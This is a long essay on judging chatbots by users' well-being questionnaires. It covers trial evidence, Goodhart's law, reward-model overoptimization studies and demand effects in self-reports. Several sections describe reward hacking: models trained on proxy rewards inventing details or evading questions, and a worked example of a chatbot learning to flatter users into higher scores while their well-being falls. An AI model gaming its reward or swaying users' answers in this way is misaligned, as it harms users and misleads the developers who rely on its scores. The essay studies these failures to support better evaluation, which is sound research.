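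The hobby group was as important as the scales, because without it the advice would have appeared to work. At the follow-up, people in the study who had followed the chatbot's advice had gained 0.11 more in well-being than those who hadn't, but the corresponding difference in the hobby group was 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who readily report following advice may also readily report feeling better, perhaps because they think the study expects it. Answers to the direct question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" also didn't differ between the advice groups and the hobby group. A satisfaction question can apparently give the right answer if researchers ask it weeks later and include a comparison group.

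The two-item versions of the depression and anxiety scales have established clinical thresholds, so the researchers could count how many people crossed from below to above them, which a satisfaction question doesn't allow. About 6% to 8% of people crossed a threshold or got reliably worse in other ways, at very similar rates in every group. This makes it less likely that a flat average hid serious harm to a few people, though the participants came from the general population and had only one conversation each.

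Timing matters as much as the choice of questions. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who talked with a chatbot reported higher well-being at that moment than people who wrote in a journal, particularly when the topic was negative. The paper leaves open whether the gain lasts. Kirk and colleagues found that it probably doesn't. The warm versions improved mood by 2.5 points more than the cold ones right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month and never appeared on the longer scales. A developer who asked users how they felt at the end of each chat would get much more favorable answers than one who waited.

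### Could the scales be too insensitive to move?

The other possible explanation is that people were better off but the scales didn't detect it. This could happen if the studies were too small, but that is hard to argue for Kirk and colleagues' work. Their interval for emotional health excludes any benefit above 0.05 standard deviations, which would be about a third of a point on the Satisfaction with Life Scale if its standard deviation were 6.5.

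However, a precise result doesn't help if λ, the strength with which the items respond to the construct, is close to zero. Even a huge sample will then show almost no change in scores, even if the construct changed. Ruling this out requires cases in which scores on the same or similar scales did change.

In the four-week trial, people who discussed emotional matters ended up 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health than those who discussed politics. In the advice trial, participants whose version of GPT-4o had their questionnaire answers and background details scored 0.05 higher on well-being at the follow-up than those whose version lacked this information. Both differences are tiny, and both intervals come within 0.01 of zero. But unless the differences arose by chance, they show that the scales can detect some change.

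Loneliness scores also fell when people stopped using chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States and randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service web addresses and checked participants' accounts for messages sent from other devices. Over the two weeks, scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations.

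The p-values in the paper (0.028 and 0.016) imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 for the first reduction and 0.03 to 0.30 for the second. These intervals overlap heavily, so the larger second figure is not evidence that the effect grew. The 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT as they normally would. These reports fit a real fall in loneliness, which is striking because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, not for company.

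The results call for caution because Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3. It could easily have missed an effect of 0.10, and when a small trial finds a small effect, the estimate tends to be too large. More people finished in the 14-day group (86%) than in the one-day group (74%), although adjusting for this gave similar results. Participants also knew how long they had to abstain, which may have led to demand effects even though the one-day control group was meant to reduce them.

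Two weeks after the experiment in the same trial, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group did, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages sent or time spent. The records come from fewer people and vary a lot, so they can't prove that the reports were wrong. They do suggest that people who have just abstained for two weeks may overstate how much they have changed, which could include how much their loneliness has changed.

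The trial found no effect on emotional state or general well-being, but this result is less informative than the flat scores in the four-week study. At the follow-up, the estimate for emotional state was 0.08 in favour of the 14-day group, and its p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.22. The trial therefore can't exclude an improvement of 0.2, which would matter to a company with millions of users.

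Narrower constructs may change sooner than broad ones. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that long exposure to sycophantic advice can affect people's social satisfaction, while Zhao and colleagues note that longitudinal studies of similar length have found little change in general well-being. A chatbot might replace company, which a social satisfaction scale measures more directly than a general well-being scale does. Evaluating a chatbot with a single broad scale could therefore miss a change that a more specific one would show.

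Scores on broader scales can also improve when a program is designed to raise them. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomized trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students, in which scores for positive emotions and resilience improved. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* mentions promising results for clinical symptoms in the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. Students who receive a well-being app know what it is for, so part of the improvement may be only in their answers. Still, both results are some evidence against blaming questionnaires in general for the flat scores of ordinary chatbots.

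The scales surely still miss some effects. Most adults in a general sample have few symptoms of depression, and someone who already scores 0 on a depression scale can't improve on it, so such scales can detect harm to these people much more easily than benefit. The standard PHQ also covers the past two weeks, which a 20-minute conversation can't change. If answers to it change within half an hour, they reflect passing mood or a different reading of the question, and combining them with mood ratings in one score makes it hard to tell which changed.

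A trial could test whether the scales are too insensitive to detect a benefit by adding a group that receives something already known to help, such as a course of therapy. If that group's scores rose and the chatbot group's didn't, insensitive scales would no longer plausibly explain the chatbot group's result. For now, the evidence is strong against a sizeable benefit from a month with a warm chatbot, but much weaker against benefits that are very small, take longer to appear or reach only people who were doing badly at the start.

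### Scores without a comparison group

Companies can also survey their existing users, which is cheaper than running an experiment and includes people who have used the product for a long time. The drawback is that users choose how much to use it and for what.

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) is the most recent example. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. Users answered questions about their life satisfaction, how capable they felt, how well they knew themselves and how close they were to other people. The last three qualities are based on self-determination theory, a psychological theory of people's basic needs. In the first survey, about 70% said their lives were going well or very well, a share similar to that in the general public.

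Six months later, life satisfaction, self-knowledge and relationships had hardly changed. Average self-rated capability had fallen from 4.21 to 4.12, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The largest drop was on an item about building new skills and knowledge. Scores on that item fell by 0.27 among users aged 18 to 24, three times the drop in the whole sample, but rose slightly among those over 55. In interviews, 25% of the youngest users said AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of those over 45.

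The study can't show that Claude made people feel less capable, because it had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI. Their scores might have fallen just as much over the same months. A bad job search, for example, could easily make a young person feel less capable in September than in March. Only 28% of the original sample completed both surveys, and they may not be typical of the rest. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the main limitation, which is that the data can't show whether AI use affects well-being, well-being affects AI use, or something else affects both.

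The results don't rule out AI as a cause of the decline either. The Chinese report argues that AI is not the cause, because capability did not fall more among people who used Claude more, and rose slightly among those whose use had increased. But everyone in the sample was already an active user, and if using AI at all makes people practise their skills less, heavy and light users could both lose confidence. People who feel capable may also find more uses for Claude, which would hide any harm from heavy use.

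The same problem affects the study's main finding, that people who used AI deliberately had higher well-being scores than people who used it out of habit. Both measures came from the users' own answers, and someone who tends to describe themselves favourably will probably say both that they control their AI use and that they are satisfied with life. An experiment that helped a random half of users plan their AI use could show whether deliberate use improves well-being or whether the link comes from how people describe themselves.

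In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT by text or voice. MIT Media Lab's *openai mit research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that brief use of voice was associated with better well-being and prolonged daily use with worse. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice, but participants largely decided how long to talk. Lonely people may have talked for longer, so the link with prolonged use doesn't show that long conversations reduced well-being.

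The same collaboration studied how people use ChatGPT outside the trial and found that emotional conversations made up a large share of use for only a small group, even among heavy users of voice. This group was more likely to say they considered ChatGPT a friend. If 2% of users lost half a standard deviation in well-being and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for any of these studies to detect. An average score on a validated scale is therefore weak evidence about the users of most concern, unless researchers identify them in advance and report their scores separately.

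### A scale that did not fit the conversation

A scale can also fail because its questions don't apply. The Working Alliance Inventory has decades of evidence behind it in psychotherapy, but the psychiatrists who played patients for Schmidgall and colleagues marked the whole inventory "not applicable" in 50 of 120 conversations. They did so because its items ask about matters such as agreement on the tasks and goals of a continuing therapy, and a single interview to gather a patient's history often has neither.

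Each scenario had two conversations, one with the trained model and one with the original. Only 21 of the 60 pairs had usable inventory scores for both, with averages of 2.45 for the trained model and 2.48 for the original. Questionnaires about the consultation itself showed clearer differences. On a checklist of 11 communication behaviours, the trained model showed 82% and the original 65%. On four questions about empathy and attention to the patient's concerns, the trained model scored 3.18 out of 5 and the original 2.63. The trained model also scored higher on a patient questionnaire from the British medical regulator, but the difference was not statistically significant. The psychiatrists thus noticed differences in how the two models treated them that the inventory was not suited to recording.

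The missing answers could also have biased the comparison. The trained model typically wrote 60 messages in an interview, while the original wrote only 8. A patient may have more to say about their bond with an interviewer after 60 messages, so the conversations that received scores could be unrepresentative in different ways for the two models.

Researchers evaluating a chatbot can report the blank forms and call the result inconclusive, as Schmidgall and colleagues did, but a training algorithm needs a number for every conversation it learns from. Dropping the blank forms would exclude 42% of these interviews from training. Counting them as zeros would reward the model for making the items seem applicable, for instance by proposing long-term therapy goals to someone who had come only for an assessment.

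## Why can a score rise when the person is no better off?

Once a company trains a chatbot on these scales, users' scores can rise while their lives stay the same or get worse. To see how, it helps to write a user's score as a sum:

X = T + B + E

X is the total score on the questionnaire, and T is the part that comes from the construct, such as how satisfied the user really is with life. B is response bias, and E is random error, which averages to zero. Classical test theory counts a steady bias as part of T, but here it is part of B.

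### Only bias that the model can change matters

Suppose a company randomly assigns many users to two versions of a chatbot. The difference between their average scores is

(T₁ − T₂) + (B₁ − B₂)

If people overstate their satisfaction by three points whichever version they used, the biases cancel and the difference in scores is all T. The same happens in training, because the algorithm compares replies, and adding three points to every reward doesn't change which replies do best. Training can therefore increase bias only where the model's own behaviour affects B. Near the top of a scale, though, a constant bias can hide part of a real gain. Someone whose real satisfaction rises from 31 to 34, and who always adds three points, will report 34 and then 35, because 35 is the maximum on the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

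Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) observed this difference in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, in experiments on reward models, which are trained to predict how good people would find a reply. They trained small language models to score well on weak reward models (the proxies), then checked the results against the combined score of two stronger ones (the gold reward). Proxies built from the same model family as the model in training overrated its replies by about 0.1 standard deviations. They did so before training too, and this bias did not make those proxies easier for the model to exploit.

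The proxies also gave about the same score to replies that followed a user's wrong suggestion as to replies that didn't, and this sycophancy stayed about as common as before. But one proxy scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty. Models trained to score well on it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%. Similarly, a user's general habit of agreeing with questionnaire items is less of a problem than a tendency to agree more after flattery, because that tendency would reward the model for flattering.

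### Selecting high scores

Suppose the company has written many versions of a chatbot, tests them all and keeps the ones with the highest scores. Suppose also that T accounts for 64% of the variance of X across versions, and that T, B and E are independent and normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

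expected T = mean T + 0.64 × (X − mean X)

The 0.64 is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. A version that scores 5 points above average will, on average, be 3.2 points better for its users, and the other 1.8 points are bias and luck. The real gain is smaller than the apparent one, but the company still benefits from choosing the top scorer.

Testing more users shrinks E but not B, and high reliability doesn't rule out a large B. If T, B and E made up 64%, 23% and 13% of the variance, reliability would still be 0.87, the figure reported for the Satisfaction with Life Scale. To compare versions of a chatbot, T's 64% share must also hold for differences between versions, not just between people. It could be much lower there, because people differ widely in life satisfaction and chatbots seem to change it very little.

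*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of error to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The company can shrink each score towards the average in proportion to how much of it is likely to be error. If 64% of a 3-point lead is likely to be real, the lead is worth 1.92 points. A 2.5-point lead in a bigger test, where 90% is likely to be real, is worth 2.25 points, so the version with the lower score is the better choice.

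### Learning to sway the answers

Unlike selection, reinforcement learning changes what the model does, so it can produce bias that didn't exist when psychologists validated the scale.

Let a be the effort a model puts into helping the user and b the effort it puts into swaying the user's answers. Each unit of either raises the score by one point. Both are difficult to train, because training has to find the behaviour and usually penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Suppose the total difficulty is 2a² + b²/4, so the first unit of helping adds 2 and the first unit of swaying adds only 0.25. Swaying adds less because it is probably easier to put someone in a good mood before a questionnaire than to improve their life.

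If swaying does no harm, the score rises by a + b, and training looks for the largest value of

a + b − 2a² − b²/4

A small increase in a changes this by 1 − 4a per unit, which reaches zero at a = 0.25. A small increase in b changes it by 1 − b/2 per unit, which reaches zero at b = 2. The score therefore rises by 2.25 while well-being rises by only 0.25, so the company believes it has helped users nine times as much as it has.

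Now suppose each unit of b also costs the user 0.5 of well-being, perhaps because flattery persuades them to put off a difficult conversation. Well-being changes by a − 0.5b. The score still includes the bias b, so it changes by a − 0.5b + b, or a + 0.5b. Training then maximizes

a + 0.5b − 2a² − b²/4

The best a is still 0.25. The change per unit of b is now 0.5 − b/2, which reaches zero at b = 1, so the best b is 1. The score rises by 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, while well-being changes by 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25.

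More harmful ways of swaying answers don't always leave users worse off. If each unit of swaying lowers well-being by h, training leads to b = 2(1 − h) units, and well-being changes by 0.25 − 2h(1 − h). This change is negative when h is between about 0.15 and 0.85. It is lowest at 0.5, because the questionnaire only partly registers moderate harm. Above 0.85, the harm lowers the score so much that training makes little use of swaying.

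The effort values are invented, so the exact figures mean little. But neither calculation uses the 64% from the selection example. The outcome depends on how easy it is to sway the person's answers compared with helping the person, and a validation study doesn't measure that.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later.

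*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a score can rise when the person is no better off. One is regressional Goodhart, the loss that comes from selecting high scores when they are partly due to luck. It occurs with any imperfect measure.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches unusual cases in which the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible replies. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each. One of these has a true quality of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62, and the other has a quality of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48. The third reply is rare and has a quality of 0.4, but its reward is 0.64 because it has a feature that the reward overvalues. Before training, reward and quality correlate at 0.88, which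 would be an excellent result for a questionnaire. But a model trained to get the highest reward will always give the third reply, which is the worst.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure without advancing the goal, as when a teacher teaches test-taking instead of the subject. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different aims exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which an incentive leads the agent to change something that affects the score but had gone unnoticed because it had always been constant. A language model that sways people's questionnaire answers fits this description well.

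The law doesn't mean that every target does harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) worked out what happens to a goal when someone keeps only the cases whose score exceeds a threshold, and then raises the threshold. Let V be the variance of the goal, W the variance of the discrepancy between score and goal, and C the covariance of goal and discrepancy. If everything is normally distributed and V is larger than W, the average goal among the selected cases grows in proportion to the threshold, at a rate of

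(V + C) / (V + W + 2C)

With V = 0.64, W = 0.36 and C = 0, this gives the 0.64 in the selection example. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between score and goal among the selected cases shrinks towards zero, but the goal keeps improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. In the selection example, the correlation is 0.80 overall and only about 0.38 among the top 1% of scores, but the average T in that group is 2.1 standard deviations above the overall mean of T. A weaker correlation among high scorers is therefore not evidence of harm.

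Harm is possible when the discrepancy varies more than the goal and tends to be large where the goal is low. With V = 1, W = 4 and C = −1.5, the rate is −0.25, so each extra point of score comes with a quarter-point drop in the goal. Harmful swaying follows the same pattern because it raises B while lowering T.

Extreme errors in the score can also make optimization harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores if the error is independent of the goal and has a thicker power-law tail than the goal does. A distribution with a power-law tail produces very large values unusually often. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption and studied a case in which errors tend to be large when the goal is low. As the score threshold rises, the average goal among the cases above it falls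 towards its minimum. Unexpectedly, it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, so how the error depends on the goal can matter as much as how extreme the error gets.

Limits on questionnaire totals give some protection against extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn unlimited reward while staying almost identical to the original model and being no more useful. A bounded reward rules this out. But the paper's proof that optimization helps when errors are light-tailed requires the errors to be independent of the goal and the goal to be able to improve without limit. Flattery that makes people's lives worse violates the first condition, and life satisfaction scores violate the second because they have a maximum. Limits on the total also wouldn't prevent the harm in the second worked example,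 where a rise of 0.75 points was enough to cause it.

### How far optimization has gone wrong in practice

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this effect carefully in reward models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels and optimized a language model to raise the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but the large model's score, called the gold score, rose at first and then fell.

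Gao and colleagues also found formulas for the gold score. In these formulas, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. When they generated many replies and kept the one the small reward model scored highest, the gold score followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, d(α − β log d). With only independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising, so they attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. More data and larger reward models delayed or reduced the fall.

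The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work found similar declines with Direct Preference Optimization, the method Baruch and colleagues used for their counselling model. It also reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but by less each time.

The quality of the replies doesn't always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues found that gold reward levelled off while the proxy score kept rising. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in the proxy score had no matching gain in gold reward. The same measure is 89% in the first worked example and 133% in the second, where it exceeds 100% because the goal fell. They attribute the levelling off to a penalty on KL divergence. Their models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

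Two of their proxies agreed with the gold reward equally often, on about 80% of new pairs of replies. Training against one produced the models that invented details, while models trained against the other left 67% and 98% of neutral factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. The researchers could have predicted very little about how training would exploit each proxy from its accuracy before training. Two life satisfaction scales with the same validity coefficients could differ just as much in how training exploits them.

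Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data to the picture. They proved, in a simplified model, that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that training allows, M is the number of comparisons in the data, p is the fraction of possible replies that suit a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of true reward. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a company with little data gains nothing by increasing K. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 37%. In experiments over that range, the predicted dependence on M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain.

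All these experiments used a reward model as the standard of truth, so they leave out any mismatch between what people answer and what they want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. This makes their results too optimistic when applied to questionnaires. More completed questionnaires would make predicted scores more accurate, but the predictor would also learn any bias in users' answers.

### Checking with a measure kept out of training

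A held-out measure covers the same construct but is not used in training. If a company trains a model on one life satisfaction scale and users also score higher on another, the improvement is more likely to be real.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows that a good check can give clear evidence that a model's answers got worse while its reward rose. As a language model trained on legal questions, its reward kept rising and its answers gained citations and legal phrasing. On 320 questions kept out of training, 141 of its answers went from right to wrong, and only 4 went from wrong to right.

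Unlike legal questions, life satisfaction has no correct answers to check against. A second questionnaire has a score of X′ = T + B′ + E′, and the model may also affect B′. In the second worked example, well-being falls by 0.25 points. A held-out scale that was half as easy to sway would gain 0.5 points from bias, so its score would still rise by 0.25. The company would see a smaller gain than on the trained scale and might conclude that its model helps. The best check would be a measure that flattery is unlikely to move in the same way.

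A held-out measure also loses its value once a company uses it to choose which version to release. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they used the gold reward in part of the training, so they switched to separate judge models for the final comparison.

Researchers can also look for gains that appear only on certain items. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) models a treatment's effect on the answer to item i as β + ζᵢ, where β is the effect on the average item and ζᵢ is the item's deviation from it. In data from 5,313 patients in 24 antidepressant trials, the standard deviation of ζᵢ was nearly as large as β, mainly because the drugs had more effect on six core symptoms than on the rest of the 17-item scale.

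Uneven gains don't prove that a model has gamed a questionnaire, because a real treatment produces them too. Stronger evidence would be an improvement on the items used in training but not on similar items left out. With so few items, some doubt remains even with a huge number of users. If β is 0.2 and the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over five items has a standard error of about 0.09 as an estimate for similar items, however many people answer.

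### Testing whether the questions still mean the same

Tests of measurement invariance can also check for response shift, a change in how people understand or use a scale. Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021) distinguish three kinds in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*. In recalibration, people change the standard behind their answers, so "occasionally" feeling sad means something different after therapy. In reprioritization, some parts of the construct become more or less important to them. In reconceptualization, they change their understanding of the construct, as when someone begins to think of poor sleep as part of depression.

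Any of these can make a change in score misleading, but the effect seems to be small in ordinary treatment. Verdam and colleagues reanalysed four trials of psychological treatments and found signs of response shift in the treated groups of every dataset and in some control groups, but correcting for it barely changed the trials' results. *Measurement Invariant but Non-Normal Treatment Responses in Guided Internet Psychotherapies* (Rosenström, Ritola and colleagues, 2021) found that an anxiety scale and a depression scale each measured the same thing throughout treatment in about 6,100 patients.

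Other studies found less stability. In *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire in a German sample*, scores at 2, 4, 6 and 12 months were comparable with one another but not with scores from the first assessment. *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment* found that the relationship between the items and depression changed during treatment in adolescents' self-ratings, and that the factor structure of the clinicians' scale also changed.

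Comparing scores from before and after training is hard to interpret because a scale can work differently at a later assessment even when no trained chatbot is involved. A better approach is to randomly assign users to the trained or the original model and test invariance, which means checking whether the scale works the same way in both groups, at the same point in time. This test could detect whether the last two items of the Satisfaction with Life Scale had become easier to agree with in only one group.

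However, an invariance test can't detect a bias that affects the items in the same proportions as the construct does. Suppose one extra unit of satisfaction raises one item by 1 point and another by 0.8. A good mood that raises them by 0.5 and 0.4 has the same effect on the scores as half a unit of extra satisfaction, so a scale can pass the test even if the whole gain is bias.

A chatbot might persuade a user to expect less from life, and the user might then sincerely report being more satisfied. Verdam and colleagues note that therapy often tries to change how people see things, so a response shift can be one of its benefits. The Satisfaction with Life Scale measures a person's own judgment, so it is unclear whether a change of standards belongs in T or in B, and no statistical test can settle the question.

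### Do limits and combined measures help?

The usual precaution is to limit how far training can move the model. In the second worked example, doubling both costs halves a and b, so the score rises by 0.375 and well-being falls by 0.125. The limit halves the harm but doesn't turn it into a benefit, because the ratio of helping to swaying stays the same.

Limiting optimization helps more when real improvements come before exploitation, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, because stopping near the peak gold score keeps most of the benefit. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early and gave no better gold score for a given distance from the original model. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) similarly argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount can both avert disaster and produce valuable results.

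It is hard to know when to stop training. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers should stop early enough to leave a margin. KL divergence is a poor guide to how large that margin should be. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01. Frequent checks on held-out measures would give a better warning, but if the measure is a questionnaire about the past month, the warning comes a month late.

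Combining measures can change what the model learns if their biases differ. Suppose the company in the second worked example rewards the average of its questionnaire and a measure that the model can't sway. The questionnaire rises by a + 0.5b and the other measure by a − 0.5b, so the average rises by a. Swaying no longer raises the reward, so b falls to zero and well-being rises by 0.25. But if the model can sway both measures equally, the average still rises by a + 0.5b and well-being falls by as much as before. Adding a second self-report scale may therefore help very little.

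Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest research on combining measures, but the evidence from reward models is mixed. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model with the lower of two proxies' scores, which should prevent it from exploiting just one. Its replies became much longer, and judges preferred them to the original model's replies 61% of the time, compared with 67% after ordinary training. Both proxies tended to overrate long replies, which may explain why combining them didn't help.

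Wang and colleagues checked randomly chosen replies with a better measure, the gold reward. They used it in place of the proxy score and subtracted a penalty if the proxy score was much too high. Checking 20% of replies with a mild penalty raised the preference rate to 71%, but checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large gave 67%, no better than no checks. For a questionnaire reward, this would mean assessing perhaps a fifth of users in a more trustworthy way, which costs far more than sending them a form.

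## How do being asked and guessing what is wanted change people's answers?

A company that sends its users a questionnaire may change what it is trying to measure. Questions about loneliness can make people notice how lonely they are, and most users will guess that the company hopes for good news. Psychologists encountered these problems long before chatbots existed, and their experiments give some idea of how large the effects are. When two versions of a chatbot are compared, a bias of the same size in both groups cancels, so these effects distort the comparison only if one version's users are more biased than the other's.

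### First answers run high

Reactivity is any change in people's answers or behaviour that measurement itself causes. One kind is the question-behaviour effect, in which asking people whether they plan to exercise can make them a little more likely to do it, perhaps because the question reminds them of something they already meant to do. If a form asks a chatbot's users how often they see friends, a few might call one, and their lives would really improve because of the form rather than the chatbot.

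Reactivity can also change answers when nothing else has changed. People tend to report fewer symptoms the second time researchers ask. Psychologists called this the attenuation effect, a name that implies the later answers are too low. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues found in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports* (2018) that the first answers are more likely to be too high.

In four experiments, people started the same questionnaire at different times. In the first, most of the law graduates kept a diary of their moods and symptoms for 44 days, from five weeks before their bar exam to a week after it. Others began later, so on certain days newcomers and regular diarists answered the same questions. The diarists' anxiety rose as the exam approached and fell sharply afterwards. But a week after the exam, newcomers reported 0.84 standard deviations more morning anxiety than the diarists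 did. This figure is imprecise because there were only 23 of these newcomers, but it is hard to see why they would really have been so anxious after the exam was over.

The effect was smaller when students answered every two months instead of every day. First reports of their own mental distress were 0.29 standard deviations too high, and first reports of a roommate's distress were 0.13 too high.

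Two other teams then found little or no sign of the effect, so Anvari, Efendic and colleagues tested it on 5,285 people recruited online (*Bias in Self-Reports*, 2023). One group answered twice and the other only on the second occasion. First-time respondents reported 0.33 standard deviations more anxious mood than people who had answered the day before. On the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts, the difference was 0.13 after a gap of two weeks. Anvari and colleagues point out that one of the earlier null results came from a diary study in which some people first answered the relevant items several days in. The other study compared people only with themselves over time, so real changes in mood could have hidden the effect.

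Nobody has established the cause, but familiarity with the questions is a plausible one. In another experiment, Anvari and colleagues did not give anyone the anxiety items until the second day. People who had answered other questions the day before reported about as much anxiety as people who hadn't, which counts against the idea that taking part calms people. Shrout and colleagues found that students showed no elevation at the start of a study about their exam if they had already kept the same diary for a week in a supposedly unrelated health study.

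An effect of 0.13 is large for chatbot research. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues ruled out any benefit of warmth to emotional health above 0.05. A company that gave users a depression scale before and after a month with its chatbot, with no comparison group, could easily report an improvement more than twice as large as 0.05 when nobody had improved. Life satisfaction ratings seem less affected by repeated asking. In a later experiment with 3,329 people, the average rating was 6.22 out of 10 among first-time respondents and 6.23 among second-time respondents.

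Randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot removes the problem if both groups fill in the same forms at the same times, but it may not if one version also asks about symptoms in conversation. If only the new version checks every few days how users are sleeping and whether they feel down, its users will have practiced answering very similar questions before the first official PHQ-9, and their scores may be lower for that reason alone. The second-day experiment suggests that practice with different questions isn't enough to lower scores, so this concern applies mainly to chatbots that ask about much the same symptoms as the scale.

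If some users are answering a form for the first time and others for the fifth, the training algorithm will give slightly too much credit to whatever the model wrote to the experienced users. Comparing only users who have filled in the form the same number of times would solve this.

### Guessing what the asker wants

The psychiatrist Martin Orne argued in 1962 that people in experiments try to be good subjects by working out what the researcher expects and helping to confirm it. In his account, they get clues from the advertisement, the instructions and how the researcher treats them. Psychologists call the resulting changes in behaviour or answers demand effects. A user who likes a chatbot and thinks its makers want to show that it reduces loneliness might say they feel lonely "sometimes" when "often" would be more accurate.

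Researchers can't easily see what participants have guessed about a study, but they can tell participants what they expect. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) did this in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, with about 19,000 online participants and 11 standard economics tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. They gave some people a weak hint, saying they expected participants to give, work or invest more than they normally would, and told others they expected less. The two groups' choices differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. When the researchers gave a strong hint, telling people "You will do us a favor" by choosing more, or by choosing less, the average difference was 0.6 standard deviations.

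The logic is that if unspoken pressure is weaker than the spoken kind, people's natural choices lie somewhere between the two groups' averages. The same reasoning puts limits on the difference between two chatbots. Let m₁⁺ be the average score among users of the new version whom researchers have told to expect good results, m₁⁻ the average among those told to expect bad ones, and m₀⁺ and m₀⁻ the same for the old version. The true difference then lies between

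m₁⁻ − m₀⁺ and m₁⁺ − m₀⁻

If hints move each group's answers by 0.065 in either direction and the new version appears 0.05 better, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.18. People guessing what is wanted could therefore account for all of the 0.05 difference, but not all of a difference of 0.3.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, were more reassuring. They repeated five political science experiments with over 12,000 respondents. In one, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and half of them saw an article stressing the group's right to free speech. Separately, the researchers told some respondents what they expected to find. They then calculated

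(treated − control, among people who knew the hypothesis) − (treated − control, among people who had not been told)

This number would have been positive if respondents had tried to help, but on average it was indistinguishable from zero. Even a $0.25 bonus for supporting the hypothesis had no effect in the samples from a survey company, though it did have one among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

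*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from 2,254 people. Telling participants the hypothesis changed what they believed the study was about, but not their behaviour, judgments or attitudes. One of the three experiments tested a programme meant to change attitudes towards a group, which resembles a well-being chatbot more than a game about money does.

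*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* provides the widest evidence, combining 252 effects from 52 studies that deliberately told participants what to expect. On average, this moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). But this average is little use as a standard correction, because the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89. If the effects are normally distributed with the spread that the meta-analysis reports, about a quarter of them go against the hypothesis.

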